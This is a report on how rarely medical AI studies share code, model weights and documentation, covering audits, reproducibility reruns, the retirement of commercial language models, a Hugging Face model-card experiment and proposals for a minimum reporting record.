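Reviewers in several medical fields have counted how many studies share their code. Sounack and colleagues screened the largest sample, 3,967 studies of clinical prediction models. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* is closest in subject to the readmission model. Of two other reviews, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* covers cancer scans and *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* covers cervical cancer.

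*Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also looked for the models themselves. It covered 268 studies published in five leading radiology journals in 2022. Of these studies, 113 used deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

| Subject | Studies that shared | What counted as sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction models | 482 of 3,967 (12.2%) | Code in a repository or appendix |
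| Predicting hospital admissions | 17 (15%) | Code |
| Explainable AI for cancer images | 65 of 371 (17.5%) | All or part of the code, even if only on request |
| Cervical cancer | 6 of 153 (3.9%) | Code |
| Deep learning in radiology | 25 of 113 (22.1%) | Training code |
| Deep learning in radiology | 13 of 113 (11.5%) | Weights, with code to run them where needed |

The definitions vary, so the order of the rows means little, but all the rates are low. The last row matters most to a hospital. A team that has the training code but not the weights or data cannot test the published model, because it cannot recreate the weights without the original patients' data.

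Simple models were available much more often. Lee and colleagues counted a regression model, which adds up a few weighted measurements, as available if the paper gave its formula or coefficients, and 88 of 120 met that standard. A group of other methods that includes tree models, like the readmission model, did little better than deep learning, with 6 of 35 available. A journal can print ten coefficients in a table, but a model with hundreds of trees has to be saved as a file and hosted somewhere.

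The review of hospital admission studies also found that documentation was often incomplete. Only 35% of the studies reported how many patients entered and left at each stage, and 56% reported how they handled missing data. The reviewers judged 68 of the 106 studies they assessed to be at high risk of bias. Six studies had put their models into clinical practice.

Code sharing has increased, but slowly. In Sounack and colleagues' sample, 4.5% of the studies from 2016 shared code, compared with 15.8% of those from 2025. Rates varied more between journals than over time. Of the 71 journals with more than ten studies in the sample, 17 had none that shared code, whereas 57.1% of the studies in *npj Digital Medicine*, which may decline a paper if important code is unavailable, did so. Journals with more sharing did not necessarily have better repositories. Across the sample, 3.9% of repositories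 included tests to check that the code works.

*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) searched the main text of a broader set of healthcare AI papers for links to code-sharing sites. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed articles had one. Code sharing was least common in studies of electronic health records, the kind of data the readmission team uses, and more common in fields such as genomics.

Audits of published papers can undercount or overcount sharing. They can miss weights released a year after publication, or a link that appears only in a supplement the auditors don't read. Lee and colleagues also excluded a group that offered its networks under a sharing agreement, an arrangement that could satisfy FAIR if the terms were public. Audits can overcount if they accept links that don't work. Of the 447 repository links that Sounack and colleagues extracted, 38 failed, mostly because the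 repository was private or the address was wrong.

### Reruns and retired models

Only a rerun directly tests whether someone else can use the work. Reruns take so much labour that most samples are small. One larger study automated them and found that 5.3% of biomedical notebooks ran to the end, but it tested code of all kinds, not just machine learning. In an intermediate approach cited by Lee and colleagues, reviewers inspected AI studies in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America. Of 218 studies, 73 shared code, but the reviewers considered the code replicable in only 24.

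*A Master Class on Reproducibility* (2026) describes students' attempts to reproduce results from published models that reconstruct MRI images from incomplete scanner data. The students had to load the trained weights and recreate a figure from the original paper. One model, MoDL, ran well enough that sharing it also let them test it on new scanning patterns. It coped with some but did worse on others.

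The students could not reproduce another study because its code and README were out of date, its training settings were incomplete, and its trained weights were missing. Their exercise covered too few models to estimate a failure rate, and experienced engineers might have repaired the code. The causes are still informative because each corresponds to something the readmission team decided to record, such as library versions and training settings.

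Vendors can withdraw commercial language models, which creates a further problem for researchers who use them. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, extracted the names of language models from biomedical abstracts published between 2022 and March 2026. They analysed 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers.

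In 41.6% of the mentions, the vendor had already retired the model when the paper appeared or had scheduled it for retirement within the following two years. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for only 16 months, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after Anthropic had retired it. The most used model, GPT-4, was due for retirement on 23 October 2026. The problem may be larger than these figures suggest, since vendors can change a model without changing its name.

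A paper can record a model's exact version, the date, the prompts and the settings so that readers know what the researchers tested, but this record can't restore the model once it is retired. For work that has to last, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with open weights and archiving a copy of the weights alongside the paper. Their own study used GPT-4o to read the abstracts, and they offer their code on request.

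### An experiment with better cards

Popular models tend to have fuller cards, but that doesn't show that cards attract users, because developers may document models more carefully when they are already popular. To test whether cards increase downloads, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and used 92 similar models with sparse cards as a comparison group.

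| | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, from 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second batch, from 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The second batch showed a large effect and the first showed none. Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a surge in one or two could account for much of the average.

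The comparison group makes this better causal evidence than a correlation, but the study supports only the conclusion that a card may increase downloads. It ran for a few weeks, and downloads are a crude measure of use. It also did not test whether people who read the new cards chose more suitable models or made fewer mistakes, which is what a hospital would want to know.

### Why the gap persists

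The experiment provides a rare measurement of how long model cards take to write. Each card took about 40 minutes and ran to roughly 600 words. The writer was a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, and a clinical card would take longer because it needs results by patient group and a list of exclusions. Still, researchers who have spent a year on a model can usually spare an afternoon to document it. Many models also lack a licence, which takes only minutes to add, so lack of time alone explains little of the missing documentation.

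The time it takes to document a model matters more when researchers get no credit for doing it. One sign of this is that the AIMe registry, where researchers can voluntarily describe their biomedical AI methods, had 35 entries when Attafi and colleagues described the DOME Registry in 2024. The DOME Registry offers some credit through medals and badges, up to "Advanced Contributor" for 50 published entries, but a badge is unlikely to help much with promotion.

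*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* found that papers that shared code received more citations. Sharing may not be the cause, since stronger groups may both share more and attract more citations anyway. Any citation benefit also comes years after the work.

Reporting standards that ask for prose are a good explanation for missing machine-readable metadata, as the review of 25 standards suggests, but they can't explain missing model weights. Standards may even encourage code sharing. In 2025, 29.7% of studies that cited TRIPOD+AI shared their code, compared with 11.8% of those that cited the older TRIPOD, whose checklist has no item on code. Authors who choose the newer standard may already be more inclined to share code, so the standard may not account for the whole difference.

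There is stronger evidence that people leave out what nobody requires. Among the journals that Lee and colleagues examined, only *Radiology* required authors to disclose code, and none required them to share the model. In *Radiology*, 14 of 21 deep learning studies shared code. Only 2 of those 21 studies made the model available, compared with 11 of 92 at the other four journals. The rule appears to have led authors to share their code but not their models.

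Hugging Face accepts nearly empty model cards. Software could fill in only one section automatically, the one on environmental impact, and Liang and colleagues found that tools for building models had generated 84.8% of these sections. It was also one of only two sections that appeared in a growing share of cards over time, while the shares for the others fell. If a hub generated more of the card from the training run, its cards would probably be more complete, although no tool can determine on its own which patients a model is unsuitable for.

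Funders may plausibly be part of the explanation, but the evidence for this is thinner. NIH's 2026 plan format has no question about metadata. However, none of these audits compares models by funder or by how closely the funder checked, so the effect of stricter checks is unknown.

Privacy is a serious reason to withhold a model's weights, since a neural network can memorise patient data, but it does not justify omitting the model's limitations. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold code, which need not contain patient data, yet studies of health records share code least. Clinical teams may be cautious by habit, or their scripts may be too closely tied to one hospital's systems to seem worth sharing.

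Commercial interests also limit sharing, though probably more for weights than for code. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* found that papers from industry shared code only slightly less often than others, so commercial secrecy can't explain most of the missing code. Paige, which makes software for pathologists, released its Virchow model under a permissive licence, but released the model's successor under one that forbids commercial use and adapted versions. Lee and colleagues warn that a strict rule on sharing models might push such developers from journals to preprint sites.

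### The case for a short required minimum

Fully documenting every model would waste effort. Of the 2.9 million public models that Erfan and colleagues found on Hugging Face, only 3.3% had more than 100 downloads. Many of the rest are experiments, copies or exercises. Writing cards for them at 40 minutes each would take about 1.9 million hours, or roughly a year's work for a thousand people, and hardly anyone would read them. Similarly, if the readmission team tried 200 combinations of settings, it would only need to log the settings and scores for the 199 it rejected.

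This argument is much weaker for a model behind a medical paper, because the paper's authors are asking readers to believe a result and another hospital may want to use the model. Even among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, most cards had no limitations section in 2022. Developers also can't always predict which experiment will become popular. A sensible compromise is to require a few items for every published model, and full documentation for those intended for use or cited as evidence.

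Several groups have proposed such a minimum. Lee and colleagues list six essential items for radiology:

- whether the training and test data are available, and how to get them;
- each preprocessing step, with software versions and settings;
- the training code and the code that runs the model;
- the weights of a deep learning model;
- the formula and coefficients of a regression model;
- if the code or model is unavailable, the reason or an alternative such as an online demonstration.

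The last item is valuable because it would let readers distinguish a team whose hospitals refused permission from one that neglected to upload the file. But the list includes neither a persistent identifier nor a licence, so a team could complete it and still leave other hospitals without a reliable link or permission to use the model. The seven-field record from the study of Hugging Face links includes licence or access terms. Wolfrath and colleagues would add a structured field for the exact version of any language model and the date the researchers used it.

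*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* describes a planned extension of TRIPOD. Sounack and colleagues, who are developing it, want it to set minimal and feasible requirements for what a repository contains. Their review identifies documentation, software dependencies and licences as the main gaps.

Someone has to enforce a minimum requirement, and the radiology results suggest that it should include the model weights explicitly. Someone also has to check the content, since nearly every bill of materials had something in the description field but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description. An editor or reviewer could read a one-page record in a few minutes and send back any meaningless answers.

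The readmission team could have filled in such a record for its first release in about an hour. The licence question alone would have led the team to stop the upload, because it had not yet asked the hospitals what it was allowed to release.
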